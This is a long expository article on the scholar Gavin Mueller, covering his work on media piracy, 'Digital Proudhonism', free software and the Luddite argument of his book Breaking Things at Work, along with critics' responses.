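# Gavin Mueller: his career and his writing on technology, labor and Luddism

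## Mueller's career and how he came to write about the Luddites

Gavin Mueller is an American media scholar who teaches new media and digital culture at the University of Amsterdam. He is best known for *Breaking Things at Work* (2021), a book about workers' fights over machinery that defends the Luddites and urges present-day Marxists to follow them. The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines, starting in 1811, in a dispute over pay, skill and control of their trade. Mueller uses "Luddism" more widely, for collective opposition to technologies that weaken workers' control over their work, but not for opposition to all technology. "I like vaccines, OK?" he said in *Lessons from the Luddites*, a December 2021 public-radio segment from On the Media.

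Several writers have tried to rescue the Luddites from their reputation as fools, and *The Luddites Were Right* (2021), an article in Current Affairs, ranked Mueller's attempt among the best. Current Affairs is a left-wing magazine sympathetic to his views, but his audience extends well beyond the left. His University of Amsterdam profile lists a BBC radio program in 2021 and three CNN appearances about the Hollywood strikes in September and October 2023. Mueller is a Marxist, but he thinks the many Marxists who expected industrial machinery to make socialism possible have trusted it too much.

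### A doctorate on piracy

Mueller earned his PhD in cultural studies at George Mason University in Virginia. The field took shape in the 1960s at the University of Birmingham in England. Its scholars treat ordinary culture, such as pop music, television or clothes, as evidence of how people live with power and sometimes resist it. A classic question at Birmingham was whether a youth subculture's style expressed a revolt that its members never put into political terms.

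He brought the same way of thinking to illegal copying. A student biography of him on Platform.coop, a site about cooperatively owned online platforms, describes a dissertation on global media piracy "from the perspective of labor and labor struggles". Mueller asked what sort of work the pirates were doing and who controlled it. In *Piracy as Labour Struggle* (2016), an article he published as a doctoral candidate, he examined electronic bulletin boards, the dial-up forums that people used before the web. He concluded that the pirates there wanted above all to go on managing their own work. His first book, *Media Piracy in the Cultural Economy* (2019), was also about piracy.

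The article draws on research into the "labor process", a term Mueller has used throughout his writing since. The term refers to how work is organized, including who does which task, with what tools, at what pace and under whose control. For example, a restaurant cook might judge when a burger is ready or follow a timer. The product is the same, but the labor process differs, and the cook who follows a timer has a weaker bargaining position because anyone can do that.

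Much of that research goes back to Harry Braverman, an American factory worker turned socialist writer, whose *Labor and Monopoly Capital* came out in 1974. Mueller told On the Media that he values how Braverman asked why people always designed workplace technology from management's side, and what it might look like if they began with workers' experience and wishes. Mueller sees this as a way to criticize industrial technology without wanting to abandon industrial society.

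### Jacobin and Viewpoint

As a doctoral student in Washington, D.C., Mueller sat on the editorial boards of Jacobin and Viewpoint. Jacobin is a socialist quarterly that claims 75,000 print subscribers and more than three million online readers a month, and Viewpoint is a more specialized journal of Marxist theory. Verso Books, which published *Breaking Things at Work*, later described him as a contributing editor at Jacobin and a member of Viewpoint's editorial collective. He was still in the collective in November 2021, according to the biography in Public Seminar's *The Hope of Pleasure in What You Make* (2021).

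Two of his Jacobin essays suggest what interested him before the book. One of them, *The Rise of the Machines* (2013), opens with a summer job at McDonald's when he was an undergraduate. He had worked in kitchens before and expected the job to be easy. Other restaurants had required him to learn at least a little cooking. At McDonald's, the cash register worked out the change, large specialized machines standardized the food, and he filled a cup by pressing the button for its size. Nearly every machine had a timer, so the kitchen was filled with buzzing and beeping at busy hours. He thought the equipment was there so that employees would need to know as little as possible. The essay's subtitle states its thesis that automation keeps people under capitalist control instead of freeing them from work. His job is one limited example of this, since the machines still left work for him to do but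 changed what he needed to know to do it, and therefore how easily the company could replace him.

The other essay, *Liberalism and Gentrification*, is about the American capital rather than machines. The Billfold's *Behind Every Jane Jacobs Comes Giuliani with his Nightstick* (October 2014) joked that the angry essay had steamed up the monitor. According to the city-planning site Planetizen, Mueller divides the capital in two. "Washington" is the city of monuments and professionals from out of town, and "D.C." is the city of residents, mostly poor and mostly Black, who are losing their neighborhoods to the newcomers.

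Mueller argues that gentrification produces racism by giving homeowners a financial stake in changing the neighborhood. In his account, bankers, developers and investors push up land values with large loans and government money, and professionals who can get a mortgage buy in. In the extract that the magazine Berfrois reprinted as *Gentrification produces racism…*, he puts the median home price at about $150,000 in 2000 and over $400,000 in 2009, with a further rise of more than 10 percent in the latest year. He notes that 10 percent of $400,000, or $40,000, is more than the median Black family's income. He argues that people whose future depends on gains of that size need the neighborhood to keep changing, whatever their liberal beliefs, and come to see the established residents as a drag on the price.

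The Baffler's *Exile on H Street*, a reply by a former Washington renter, accepts many of these dynamics but disagrees about who the gentrifiers are. Only 42 percent of the city's households owned their homes, compared with 65 percent nationally, and the share was 35 percent in Columbia Heights, a neighborhood that had become synonymous with gentrification. The reply argues that renters of modest means usually arrive first and that wealthy owners are a symptom. It favors targeting landlords through stronger eviction protections over baiting liberals. The ownership figures seriously limit how widely Mueller's explanation applies, since renters have no house prices to protect. They do less to undermine the mechanism itself, and Mueller too had named financiers and developers, ahead of homeowners, as the driving force.

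In the essay, he also infers what people will want politically from what they own. He later became warier of such inferences. In Computer Weekly's *AI interview*, from October 2023, he said that working out people's interests from their income or occupation becomes "a very complicated procedure", because so many other things come between a person's position and their politics. He credits Viewpoint's way of thinking about class, which has a different starting point, with shaping the book.

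### The route to Luddism

Mueller's immediate reason for writing about the Luddites was a debate about automation. In the early 2010s, economists and people in industry were predicting that automation would soon eliminate many jobs. Mueller recalled on *On the Media* that some on the left replied that this might not be so bad.

That reply is the core of post-work politics, the view that automation can free people from most work under different ownership or policy. Suppose a warehouse replaces its pickers with robots. A post-work socialist might welcome the robots and campaign to tax or take over the warehouse, so that the former pickers could live without the job. *Inventing the Future* by Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, which Mueller discussed with Public Seminar, is a well-known statement of the position. Left accelerationism is a related view whose supporters want to develop capitalism's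 technology further and turn it to socialist ends. Mueller's research began when such theories were in vogue, according to May Santiago's *Breaking Things at Work*, a write-up of his George Mason talk on his book of the same name. He said their logic had never quite made sense to him as a Marxist, so he began reading about automation and the struggles around it, which led him to the Luddites.

Mueller shares the post-work writers' goal of shorter working hours. He told Computer Weekly that most people work too much and that rich societies could already provide a decent life for everyone with far fewer hours. But he disagrees with them about how to get there, and expects shorter hours to come from labor politics rather than from new machines.

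He traces the dispute to technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that society must adapt to it. A manager who tells staff that fingerprint scanners are inevitable is making a determinist argument. The interviewer for Notes from Below, a socialist journal that publishes workers' accounts of their jobs, told Mueller about unionized cleaners at a British university who refused to clock in with a thumb scanner and forced their employer to remove it. Mueller was delighted. Because determinism is a claim about what must happen, even a small exception counts against it, though one scanner is little evidence that workers could stop a larger change.

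In the same interview, from shortly before the book appeared, Mueller gave his fullest account of how he came to think this way. He drew partly on his own working life, in which he said every technological change was "a terrible experience". Everyone had to spend time learning the new system, which did not do what they wanted and upset methods that he and his coworkers had figured out together. They ended up rearranging the whole day around it.

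His complaint about McDonald's was different. The machines there did what the company had bought them to do, but they left him nothing to know. In the later jobs the technology worked badly. Both complaints concern practical knowledge of the work, which the fast-food machines made unnecessary and the new systems discarded. His memories of these jobs explain where his suspicion of new technology came from. They can't establish that it generally harms workers, and plenty of people could describe a tool that made their day easier. He had already published his suspicion in the McDonald's essay eight years before the book, so he did not invent it to suit the book's argument.

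Mueller drew his theory from his reading, and he names two influences on his Marxism, Raniero Panzieri (the published transcript gives the first name as "Ranzo") and the Frankfurt School. Panzieri was an Italian socialist who founded the journal *Quaderni Rossi* in 1961, when large numbers of workers were taking jobs in Turin's car factories. He argued that employers' control over workers was built into how the factory ran, including its machines, so a change of owner would leave much of that control in place. Most of the Italian left at the time saw modern machinery as progress that socialists would one day inherit. Mueller's own view, that people should understand technology as "produced for capitalist goals", is close to Panzieri's.

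The Frankfurt School was a circle of German social theorists, formed around an institute founded in 1923, who argued that the reasoning people use to master nature can also be used to manage human beings. Mueller says only that they were critical of technology, but he says more about Walter Benjamin, a critic associated with the circle. Benjamin suggested that revolution might be less like a locomotive than like a passenger reaching for the emergency brake. He was attacking the German Social Democrats for believing that history was moving their way. Mueller says this confidence ended in fascism, which attributes a lot to one mistake. He concludes that people should stop assuming capitalist development leads toward socialism, and that advice does not depend on the history being so simple.

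In AJ+'s *Technology For (and against) The People*, Mueller also said that he wanted to rescue earlier critics of machine progress from obscurity. He named Raya Dunayevskaya, a Marxist philosopher who wrote about automation in American industry, and William Morris, the Victorian designer and socialist. Morris reviewed Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward*, a novel about a future of abundance in which machines do much of the drudgery, and complained that it looked like middle-class society with the unpleasant parts cut off. Morris thought that people valued work and that a better society would arrange it to give them some satisfaction rather than try to automate it.

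The last influence on *Breaking Things at Work* was Viewpoint's idea of class. Mueller told Notes from Below that he had this idea in mind when he called the book very "Viewpoint" in its preface. The Viewpoint editors hold that workers become a class by organizing in particular conflicts, rather than by sharing an income or occupation. Italian Marxists in Panzieri's circle and after developed this idea under the name "class composition." At Google, for instance, some of the best-paid programmers have made common cause with cafeteria staff, despite the large gap in pay. Mueller told Computer Weekly that he sees class "in a political sense" starting to appear there.

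The Luddites needed codes, discipline and neighbors who would not talk to break machines at night without being caught. They also wrote letters and petitioned the government. The authorities took years to suppress them because whole communities kept quiet. By acting together in these ways, the weavers and knitters made themselves into a movement. Mueller calls such tactics "practices of political composition", a phrase that boundary 2 online quoted in its review.

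Mueller has said more than once that he felt most solidarity in jobs where he and his coworkers were all breaking the rules, misusing the copy machine or cooking their own food on the grill at the back. Petty rule-breaking does not by itself make a labor movement, and he seems aware of this. He told Computer Weekly that many people who dodge their employers' tracking software do not think of it as political, and he described such tricks only as "potentially" where they begin to.

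### Amsterdam

Mueller was teaching in Amsterdam by the time the book came out in February 2021. Notes from Below described him as a lecturer, as did Current Affairs that June, and by November Public Seminar was calling him an assistant professor. A later Computer Weekly headline called him a professor, but AcademicTransfer's *Student Assistant in New Media & Digital Culture*, a job advertisement that closed in February 2026, still gives his title as assistant professor.

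Mueller also studies online political culture there. With his colleague Marc Tuters he studied a Reddit forum where people make jokes out of the "political compass", a square chart that sorts opinions from left to right and from authoritarian to libertarian. Their article, *Revolution by other memes* (2024), uses 300,000 opening posts to revisit the old Birmingham question about style and revolt. They found that the forum's users treat politics as a kind of style, whereas earlier subcultures used style as a stand-in for politics. Mueller now leads a grant-funded project on "tankies", a nickname for online admirers of anti-imperialist Marxism-Leninism, and AcademicTransfer mentions plans for a book. He has also continued to work on Luddism. His University of Amsterdam profile lists a Neo-Luddite Research Seminar that ran from February to June 2022, which he opened with an introduction to neo-Luddism.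 It also lists many talks since then, and the more recent ones are often about AI.

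## Media piracy, free software and the limits of independent production

Mueller spent much of the 2010s writing about the piracy of software, music and films. As a graduate student he recommended it. His short piece for Viewpoint Magazine, *Steal This Data* (2011), says that money spent on CDs and streaming goes to "the 1%" instead of to artists. It also lists benefits of piracy: students had assembled courses in radical thought from pirated books, and Nigerian video bootleggers had built a distribution network that later carried a domestic film industry. By 2018 Mueller was attacking the idea that bypassing the big media companies would free anyone.

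### Piracy as work

In *Media Piracy in the Cultural Economy*, Mueller (2019) studies piracy in terms of work rather than law or lost sales. He treats it as a symptom of how cultural work changed after the internet arrived, when more of it became informal, entrepreneurial and sometimes illegal. He therefore rejects the common view that piracy was bound to happen because digital files are easy to copy. The 138-page book covers theories of how capitalism reorganized itself before it turns to the history of piracy. His 2016 article on dial-up bulletin boards is easier to test because it describes what pirates did.

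Mueller's account begins with the hobbyist computer clubs of the 1970s, whose members shared disks and learned programming by taking the software apart together. In 1976 Bill Gates wrote them an angry letter accusing most of them of stealing his company's program. Software companies then added copy protection, which also stopped paying customers from making backups. When software magazines blacklisted programs that could break the protection, the hobbyist Charles Haight started a magazine, *Hardcore Computing*, which ran advertisements for those programs and printed instructions for breaking the protection by hand. Mueller sees this as a fight over skill, because hobbyists who couldn't open a program couldn't learn from it and became customers who had to wait for the company to sell the next one.

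Pirates on the bulletin boards organized themselves into something like a production line. A supplier bought a new game or got it from a contact inside the company. A "cracker" rewrote the code to remove the copy protection and sometimes fixed the publisher's bugs. Other members tested the result, packaged it and carried copies to other boards. They had no employer or wages. Good work earned them status and access to boards with newer files, and the group expelled anyone it caught selling. In some release notes, pirates urged users to buy the programs they liked.

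Mueller uses a distinction from the media theorist Christian Fuchs to explain how piracy could be a labor struggle when nobody was earning a wage or making a profit. Fuchs defines "work" as any activity that makes something useful and "labor" as work that someone else controls. In those terms, the pirates wanted to work without laboring. Other scholars approached piracy through ownership. *Commons, Piracy, and the Crisis of Property* (Arvanitakis and Fredriksson, 2016), published in the same journal that year, draws on interviews with Pirate Party members in five countries to examine how people construct property. Mueller's approach better explains why someone would put so much effort into cracking a game and then tell players to pay for it.

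Mueller doesn't idealize these pirates, who wanted more freedom within capitalism and had no plan to replace it. Taking part required advanced skills, and the pirates were mostly men and lived mainly in Europe and North America. He compares them to a "labor aristocracy", skilled workers who defend privileges that other workers can't share. The article relies heavily on magazines and text files that the pirates wrote about themselves, which is a weakness because people who wrote manifestos about cracking probably cared more about the craft than those who only wanted free games.

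### Proudhon, Marx and the musician's record label

*Digital Proudhonism* (July 2018) turns from the pirates to the people who drew large political hopes from them. Mueller uses the title phrase for the belief that digital technology will free independent creators once monopolies and middlemen are gone. He describes a shared attitude more than a doctrine, and says that few of the people who hold it seem to have read Proudhon.

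Pierre-Joseph Proudhon was a nineteenth-century French anarchist, famous for declaring that property is theft. Much of the French economy then consisted of small producers, who owned their tools and sold what they made. In Mueller's account, Proudhon saw capitalism as they did. A cabinetmaker who works for himself has no boss, so he notices injustice when he sells a cabinet and a dealer or monopolist sets the terms. Proudhon blamed large owners, and the state that protected them, for pushing prices away from what goods were worth. He wanted to end the monopolies and reform money so that producers could trade as equals. He also expected machines to eventually make work easier, and opposed taxes to compensate workers displaced by machines.

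Karl Marx began his analysis with a worker who owns no tools and has to sell his time. An employer pays him for the day, and he adds more value in that day than he is paid. Marx called the difference surplus value and considered it the source of profit. It arises in production, so it would exist even if every market price were fair. Marx also thought that breaking up monopolies would have no lasting effect, because competition produces them. Winning firms take over the business of losing firms, and fewer owners remain after each round.

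An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for musicians. Suppose a vinyl album sells for $20. The pressing plant charges $6, the shop keeps $4, the record label takes $8 and the musician gets $2. If she drops the label and sells just as many records, she gets $10, though she now has to do the label's work or pay someone to do it. A worker at the pressing plant adds $240 of value a day, after subtracting materials and wear on the machines, and earns $150, so the plant keeps $90. The plant charges the musician what it charged the label, so the worker still earns $150 and the plant still keeps $90. If the musician does well and hires an assistant who adds $200 a day for a wage of $140, she likewise keeps the $60 difference.

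The example follows Marx in crediting all of the added value to the worker. Many economists would credit part of the $90 to the owner's machines and the risk of buying them. But on either view, dropping the label did not benefit the worker at the plant.

Mueller's case against Proudhon himself is weaker. In *The Poverty of Philosophy*, his 1847 attack on Proudhon, Marx quotes him as writing that monopoly is "the inevitable end of competition", and agrees. So Proudhon had at least noticed the process he supposedly missed. He also had an account of exploitation at work. McKay (2024), in *Laying the Foundations*, quotes him saying that the master alone profits from the value a worker creates, and that the worker keeps a right to the product after receiving his wages. Proudhon thought employers also kept the extra output that comes from people working together, which he called "collective force".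 His example was the obelisk of Luxor, which two hundred soldiers raised in a few hours and one man could not have raised in two hundred days.

Mueller also repeats Marx's charge that Proudhon wanted money based on hours of labor. McKay, in *Proudhon's constituted value and the myth of labour notes*, replies that Marx never quoted Proudhon proposing this, and that Proudhon expected competition to settle what an hour of someone's work was worth. McKay is a committed defender of Proudhon, but the quotations are hard to dismiss. Mueller seems to have based his account of Proudhon largely on Marx, Proudhon's most hostile reader. That makes "Digital Proudhonism" a doubtful name, though the people Mueller applies it to may still hold the views he describes.

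### Where Mueller finds the same view today

Mueller's main examples come from the Free Culture movement, which campaigned in the 2000s for looser copyright so that people could share and remix existing work. Its best-known figure, the law professor Lawrence Lessig, started Creative Commons, a set of licenses that let creators give up some of their rights. Lessig treated making a music video or a mashup as a form of speech, and copyright as government regulation of that speech. Mueller objects that this makes culture look like the product of one person with something to say, when it usually takes many people to make and deliver it. The novelist and campaigner Cory Doctorow argued that copyright laws protect middlemen from creators, and he counted YouTube and Amazon as middlemen along with cinemas and cable companies.

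Napster, the music-sharing service, made such hopes seem practical by letting users copy songs directly from each other's computers. But users could find each other only through a central list that the company ran, so Napster was a middleman too.

Mueller then considers the same idea in manufacturing. Chris Anderson, who wrote a book about the "maker" movement, imagined that his grandfather, the inventor of a sprinkler system, could today have uploaded the design and had other companies produce it. Mueller asks who works at those companies. The journalist Paul Mason praised the brewer BrewDog for publishing its recipes, and added that anyone wanting to make the real beer would need only a factory, a skilled workforce, raw materials and some legal certificates. Mueller replies that this is capitalism just as Marx described it.

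The beer example works well against Mason because he had presented the recipes as a step beyond capitalism. It works less well against Lessig, who wanted to reform copyright and could be right about that without any theory of profit. Mueller partly allows for this by saying that he rejects only the larger economic and political claims people attach to criticism of intellectual property, not every such criticism. Instead of independence, he proposes that creative workers join unions and labor parties with everyone else in the production chain, including call center workers and the miners who supply tantalum for electronics, and aim for democratic control of production.

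### Miroslav's reply

Frank Miroslav replied to Mueller in September 2018 with *The Future of Digital Proudhonism*, written for the Center for a Stateless Society (C4SS), an anarchist think tank that Mueller had criticized by name.

Miroslav's best argument is that Marx's account of profit is out of date. He thinks companies now make most of their money from rents, meaning income from controlling access to something, as a landlord does. Copying a piece of software costs almost nothing, but the seller can charge $100 for it because the law stops everyone else from giving it away. If governments stopped enforcing intellectual property, he expects that the software and entertainment industries would collapse, hardware and biotechnology would suffer badly, and more wealth would change hands than ever before.

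If he is right about where profits come from, monopoly matters far more than Mueller allows. But he gives no figures for how much of modern profit is rent, and his case depends heavily on that share. He also expects capitalists to keep farming, manufacturing, retail and energy, so the worker at the pressing plant would still face the same $90 gap. His argument therefore weakens Mueller's claim that attacking monopolies misses the main source of profit, but not Mueller's claim that it wouldn't end exploitation at work.

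Marxists also disagree about rent. Jakob Rigi argued that digital information has no value in Marx's sense and that its owners collect rent. *Digital Information and Value*, a reply to him, argues that intellectual property allows a digital file to hold the value of the labor that went into it. A Marxist who agrees with Rigi could accept much of what Miroslav says about software companies and add that their rent comes from value that other workers produced.

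Miroslav's objection about competition is stronger. Mueller offers little besides Marx's authority for the idea that markets inevitably concentrate. Miroslav replies that concentration is possible but not guaranteed, since very large organizations are expensive to hold together and have trouble passing information around. He relies on Kevin Carson, a writer at the same think tank, who argues that giant factories survived in the twentieth century because states supported them. But Mueller's argument requires only that new giants can appear without the old copyright monopolies, and his examples of Uber and Airbnb suggest that they can. Admirers compared both companies with Napster for cutting out the middleman, but both then became middlemen. Miroslav also worries about concentration in industries that need enormous investment, such as chipmaking.

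Miroslav is also right that Mueller treats Carson carelessly. Anderson's makers would send their designs to factories, while Carson wants small neighborhood workshops to replace most factories. Carson had already complained in C4SS's *Paul Mason and His Critics (Such As They Are)* that some on the left lump people like him together with Silicon Valley enthusiasts. But Miroslav also misreads Mueller's joke about the brewery. He takes it to mean that capitalism without intellectual property would be the capitalism Marx described, when Mueller was drawing attention to the factory and the workforce.

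The angriest part of the reply concerns fascism. Mueller had noted that fascist groups use Bitcoin and that a proto-fascist circle in early twentieth-century France named itself after Proudhon. Miroslav rightly calls this guilt by association, since fascists' interest in Bitcoin and Proudhon has no bearing on whether monopolies cause exploitation. He also asks what democratic control would add to a free image editor like GIMP, which users can already change freely. Mueller names the organizations that might take control but doesn't describe how they would run anything. The two are closer on unions than the reply's tone suggests, since Miroslav calls Mueller's proposal that creative workers organize with others in the production chain a good one.

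### Free software: Proudhonist or Luddite?

GIMP is free software, which means that anyone may read, change and share its code. The programmer Richard Stallman protected this freedom with a legal trick he called "copyleft". His license uses copyright to require anyone who distributes a program built from the code to share their own source code too, so no company can close it off. The free software movement's great success was Linux, an operating system built mostly by volunteers.

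In 2018 Mueller traced Digital Proudhonism back to the free software movement. Observers had concluded from Linux that volunteers with their own computers might replace corporate production in general. A few years later, he told Notes from Below that free software hackers were Luddites. He argued that shared programming languages and tools let a programmer who left Microsoft take her skills with her. If each company had kept its own language, she would have been stuck, and Microsoft could have pushed her harder.

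The two judgments are compatible because he praises what programmers did for themselves and criticizes what other people concluded from it. He had made both points in 2018, when he also wrote that free licenses had protected the programmers' independence and their way of working together. Copyleft can protect programmers without being a plan for the whole economy, just as a union contract can protect the nurses at one hospital.

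The history he gave the interviewer is less reliable. Fortran and COBOL, two widely used programming languages, had American national standards in the 1960s, well before Stallman began his project in 1983. Programmers could already take some skills from one employer to another, so free software probably expanded that freedom more than it created it. Companies also benefited from free software. Rob Lucas, interviewing Stallman for New Left Review in 2018, observed that it underpinned much of the internet, but that new structures with great power over users had developed anyway. Mueller himself noted that Microsoft, the movement's longtime opponent, had bought GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open code.

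In *Specters of Ludd*, Zachary Loeb found the comparison with hackers perhaps the most troubling part of Mueller's 2021 book, and doubted that many self-described Luddites would count buying drugs with bitcoin among their causes. Mueller's own definition of Luddism raises a similar doubt. In *Decelerate Now*, Mueller (2020) says that Luddism can spread through collective action and opposes capitalist social relations. Yet in 2016 he had found that hackers' politics were not explicitly anti-capitalist, and that the pirates' defense of skill was hard to extend to ordinary users. Free software fits the part of his definition about autonomy much better than the rest.

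Mueller's hopes for the technology changed more. In 2018 he followed Marx in thinking that large-scale production, which forces people to work together, could become the basis of an economy beyond capitalism, and he called attempts to return to individual production reactionary. By the time he spoke to Notes from Below, he was warning the left against adopting capitalist infrastructure as its own. These positions are compatible, since workers could take joint control of production and still scrap many of the machines, but Mueller doesn't discuss in the 2018 article which machines would be worth keeping. The article is also hard to reconcile with his later praise of the Luddites, since Marx's complaint about Proudhon's artisans would apply to many of them.

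## Why Mueller says workplace technology is not neutral

*Breaking Things at Work* covers two centuries of fights over machinery in about 130 pages. Its argument has four premises:

1. Employers choose workplace technology, and they choose it for their own ends.
2. The technology they choose often breaks up workers' knowledge and organization.
3. Workers already resist it, usually without waiting for anyone's permission.
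4. Resisting together can turn them into a class.

Mueller concludes that Marxists should become Luddites. In a review of the book for the *Journal of Resistance Studies*, Brian Martin (2021) quotes Mueller's summary of the argument: "to be a good Marxist is to also be a Luddite".

Mueller rejects the view that machines are neutral and will serve whoever owns them. He gave Notes from Below the example of a factory where people walk from station to station, talking or smoking on the way. A manager who dislikes this can install an assembly line, which keeps each worker in one place repeating one job. A new owner would inherit that arrangement, as Panzieri argued.

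Martin points out that scholars of technology already assume that technology isn't neutral. A car or a computer has many uses, but its design makes some easier than others. Mueller's first two premises are therefore less radical than they may sound. It is harder to say how much of the harm comes from the machine and how much from the boss, and the answer varies across his own cases.

### The Luddites

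Before the factories, many textile workers made cloth at home and decided when and how to work. The new machines needed far less labor, and wages collapsed. Parliament had also passed the Combination Laws, which, as Current Affairs notes, severely limited collective action. The workers first appealed to the government, and for a time they believed the factory owners were the ones breaking the law. When their appeals failed, they turned to force. Loeb quotes a letter in the name of Ned Ludd, the movement's imaginary general, vowing to fight until the House of Commons put down "all Machinery hurtful to Commonality".

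The raids around Nottingham peaked from November 1811 to February 1812. Marxist Left Review quotes Mueller's account of masked bands who destroyed frames almost every night, which terrified the owners and pushed wages up. The poet Lord Byron, who had recently stayed in the county, told the House of Lords in 1812 that raiders had broken forty frames the evening before he left, and that nobody had resisted or detected them. He added that despite all the soldiers and police in the area, the authorities had not caught one real culprit in the act with enough evidence to convict.

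The government eventually crushed the movement with troops, hangings and transportation to penal colonies. Mueller told On the Media that it used more troops than it had fighting Napoleon on the continent. Historians usually compare the number of troops only with the army that Wellington took to Portugal in 1808.

Mueller uses this case mainly to support his third and fourth premises, since the workers resisted without direction from any party and became a movement in the process. He also wants to show that the Luddites were rational. They were skilled users of tools, and Loeb notes that they targeted workshops where owners had used the new machines as an excuse to cut wages.

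That selectiveness is good evidence against the stereotype, but it also counts against the idea that the machines themselves were the problem. Luddites might spare a frame if its owner paid the customary rate, and the stocking frame was already more than two hundred years old. Byron thought the improved machinery might have done workers no harm in better times, and he blamed a slump in trade that had left goods rotting in warehouses. Mueller writes that calling the Luddites' revolt a fight against machines makes as much sense as "saying a boxer fights against fists". The comparison is a good one, but it implies that the employers were to blame rather than the machines. His case is stronger for the gig mills and shearing frames that finished woolen cloth, because they did the work of an entire skilled trade.

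Loeb worries about what to do once everyone depends on a technology. The Luddites attacked machines that were still new, when people remembered how to live and work without them. He finds that resistance in Mueller's later cases is also strongest when a technology first arrives. Mueller's history is less useful to people in an office that has run on computers for thirty years, though free software suggests that people can sometimes change a technology after it has spread.

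### Taylor's method in America and the Soviet Union

Mueller's best evidence for the first two premises is scientific management. In the nineteenth century, factory managers often had little idea how their own products were made. If a machinist said that a part took four hours, and only machinists knew how to make it, the manager had to believe him. Machinists who agreed among themselves could therefore set the pace of the whole shop.

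Frederick Taylor, an American engineer, wanted managers to study the job, split it into small tasks, time each one and prescribe the best way to do it. The manager could then demand the part in two and a half hours and hire someone cheaper to follow the instructions. In a passage that Computer Weekly quotes, Mueller writes that the system was less about finding ideal methods than about "shattering this tremendous source of worker power".

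Milo Mirzai, a student who reviewed the book for the Political Economy Research Centre at Goldsmiths in London, reads Mueller as saying that employers automate for control and that efficiency is only the justification. That is hard to believe, because an employer who controls the pace of work can get more output for the same wages, so anyone seeking profit has reason to want both control and efficiency. Mueller said something close to this when he told Computer Weekly that efficiency means more output for the input, and that somebody somewhere usually ends up working harder. His first premise holds whether employers want control alone or both.

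Workers at the Watertown Arsenal in Massachusetts walked out over Taylor's system in 1911, and Loeb notes that Congress sided with them. Many socialists viewed the system more favorably. Lenin thought that Taylor's methods could shorten the working day once workers held power, and the Soviet Union adopted them. In *Emergency Breaks*, a review of the book in Real Life, the historian Erik Baker writes that the methods helped Soviet managers suppress resistance and eventually eliminate what remained of the revolution's economic democracy. Workers responded by sabotaging and breaking machines.

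Mueller needs this case because it comes close to an experiment. The owner changed, but the method stayed the same and workers still lost control of their work. If scientific management had been neutral, a workers' state should have been able to use it without that result. But the Soviet government was also a dictatorship that would not tolerate independent unions, so the case can't separate the effects of Taylor's method from those of the regime. More detail on what the Bolsheviks thought they were choosing would help, and Marxist Left Review's otherwise favorable review complains that Mueller doesn't cover their debate in enough depth.

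### Higher pay for less control

After the Second World War, American union leaders agreed to let managers decide how to organize production in exchange for a share of the proceeds through higher wages, pensions and health benefits. Real Life attributes this partly to the anti-communist mood of the time, when union leaders were anxious to look cooperative.

Mueller's main example is coal. Miners struck for months in 1949 and 1950 over the continuous miner, a machine they nicknamed "the man killer". Their union's president, John L. Lewis, favored mechanization so strongly that *Fortune* magazine called him "the best salesman the machinery industry ever had". The mining workforce fell by half. The philosopher Raya Dunayevskaya thought people's view of automation depended on their relationship to the machine. She quoted an autoworker who said automation had brought unemployment and overwork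 at the same time.

The two complaints can both be true if a company lays off half a crew and speeds up the rest. Dunayevskaya also thought the miners were asking what kind of work people should do, a larger question than how much they should earn. Pirani (2021), in *Luddism for age of robotics*, quotes Charles Denby, a Detroit car worker, who similarly asked why socialists assumed that being in control of an automated factory would make the work any lighter or less boring.

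Mueller argues that the unions traded away the control over work that had given them their strength. Employers used automation and container shipping to break strikes, scatter production and threaten plants with closure. He told Computer Weekly that pay was linked to productivity only briefly and unevenly, while the new technology undercut the unions that had accepted it.

Mueller's argument that the bargain was weak is persuasive, but it is less clear that refusing the machines would have saved the unions. Coal was losing customers to oil and gas in those years, so the miners' union would probably have shrunk anyway. To show that the bargain caused the decline, Mueller would need to check whether unions that kept a say over technology did better.

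### Slipping the belt

Mueller took his broad idea of sabotage from the Industrial Workers of the World (IWW), a militant American union whose members were known as Wobblies. In *Epidemic of Sabotage*, an extract from the book, Mueller (2021) describes two pamphlets the IWW published in the 1910s. Walker C. Smith, who wrote one of them, thought sabotage hurt employers financially and, more importantly, taught workers courage and solidarity. He counted refusing to adulterate food as sabotage, because workers' families ate that food. With some irony, he also applied the word to employers who stopped production by locking workers out.

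Elizabeth Gurley Flynn, the author of the other pamphlet, defined sabotage as "the deliberate withdrawal of efficiency by a competent worker". She reported a conversation from the 1913 silk strike in Paterson, New Jersey, in which a worker said he had never heard of sabotage, but that when the bosses refused him a half-day off, he would slip the belt off his machine so it wouldn't run. Other members of the strike's executive committee then admitted to doing similar things without knowing there was a name for it.

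Mueller takes his method from Flynn, who wanted organizers to find out what workers were doing and why before judging it. The Paterson story supports his third premise, that resistance already exists. But it offers little evidence about technology, since the silk worker wanted an afternoon off and had no apparent objection to the loom. Even the IWW found sabotage hard to defend publicly. After prosecutors used one of the pamphlets against an organizer, the union withdrew both and renounced sabotage.

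Mueller treats social media users as workers who produce data for the companies. Mirzai asks why, if so, this highly automated work has met little or no opposition. Mueller suggests that ad blockers are a form of Luddism, which is a clever example but a small one compared with the number of people who keep scrolling. Mirzai concedes that a full answer may be outside the scope of such a short book, but the question still counts against the third premise if Mueller means it to cover unpaid activity online.

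### From rule-breaking to a class

The fourth premise relies on the theory of class composition that Mueller found at *Viewpoint*, and the Paterson committee illustrates it well. Each member had alone slipped a belt or done something similar. When they compared notes, they found they had something in common. Mueller described the same process to Computer Weekly, using the example of remote workers who fool tracking software by putting an analog watch under the computer mouse. When one of them learns that a colleague on the call is doing it too, he said, "that's where things start to happen".

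Pirani doubts that this can extend from one workplace to a whole society. He draws on André Gorz, a French socialist philosopher who argued in 1980 that production had become too complex and international for the workers in any one factory to take it over. They could still refuse particular conditions, but Gorz considered this a "negative and subordinate" kind of power. The university cleaners, for example, got rid of their thumb scanner, but their employer still ran the university.

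Mueller partly concedes the point. He told Bright Green, a British political website, that not all politics takes place on the shop floor and that people have to work at other levels too. He said left-wing election campaigns had fallen short partly because their supporters were fragmented, and that building on people's existing struggles could fix this. In his 2020 essay, Mueller rejects the demand for a plan. He cites the philosopher Louis Althusser's view that the Russian Revolution succeeded because many separate conflicts, some of them foreign to its aims, came together. That may be true of revolutions, but a union organizer would learn little from it about what to do after removing the scanner.

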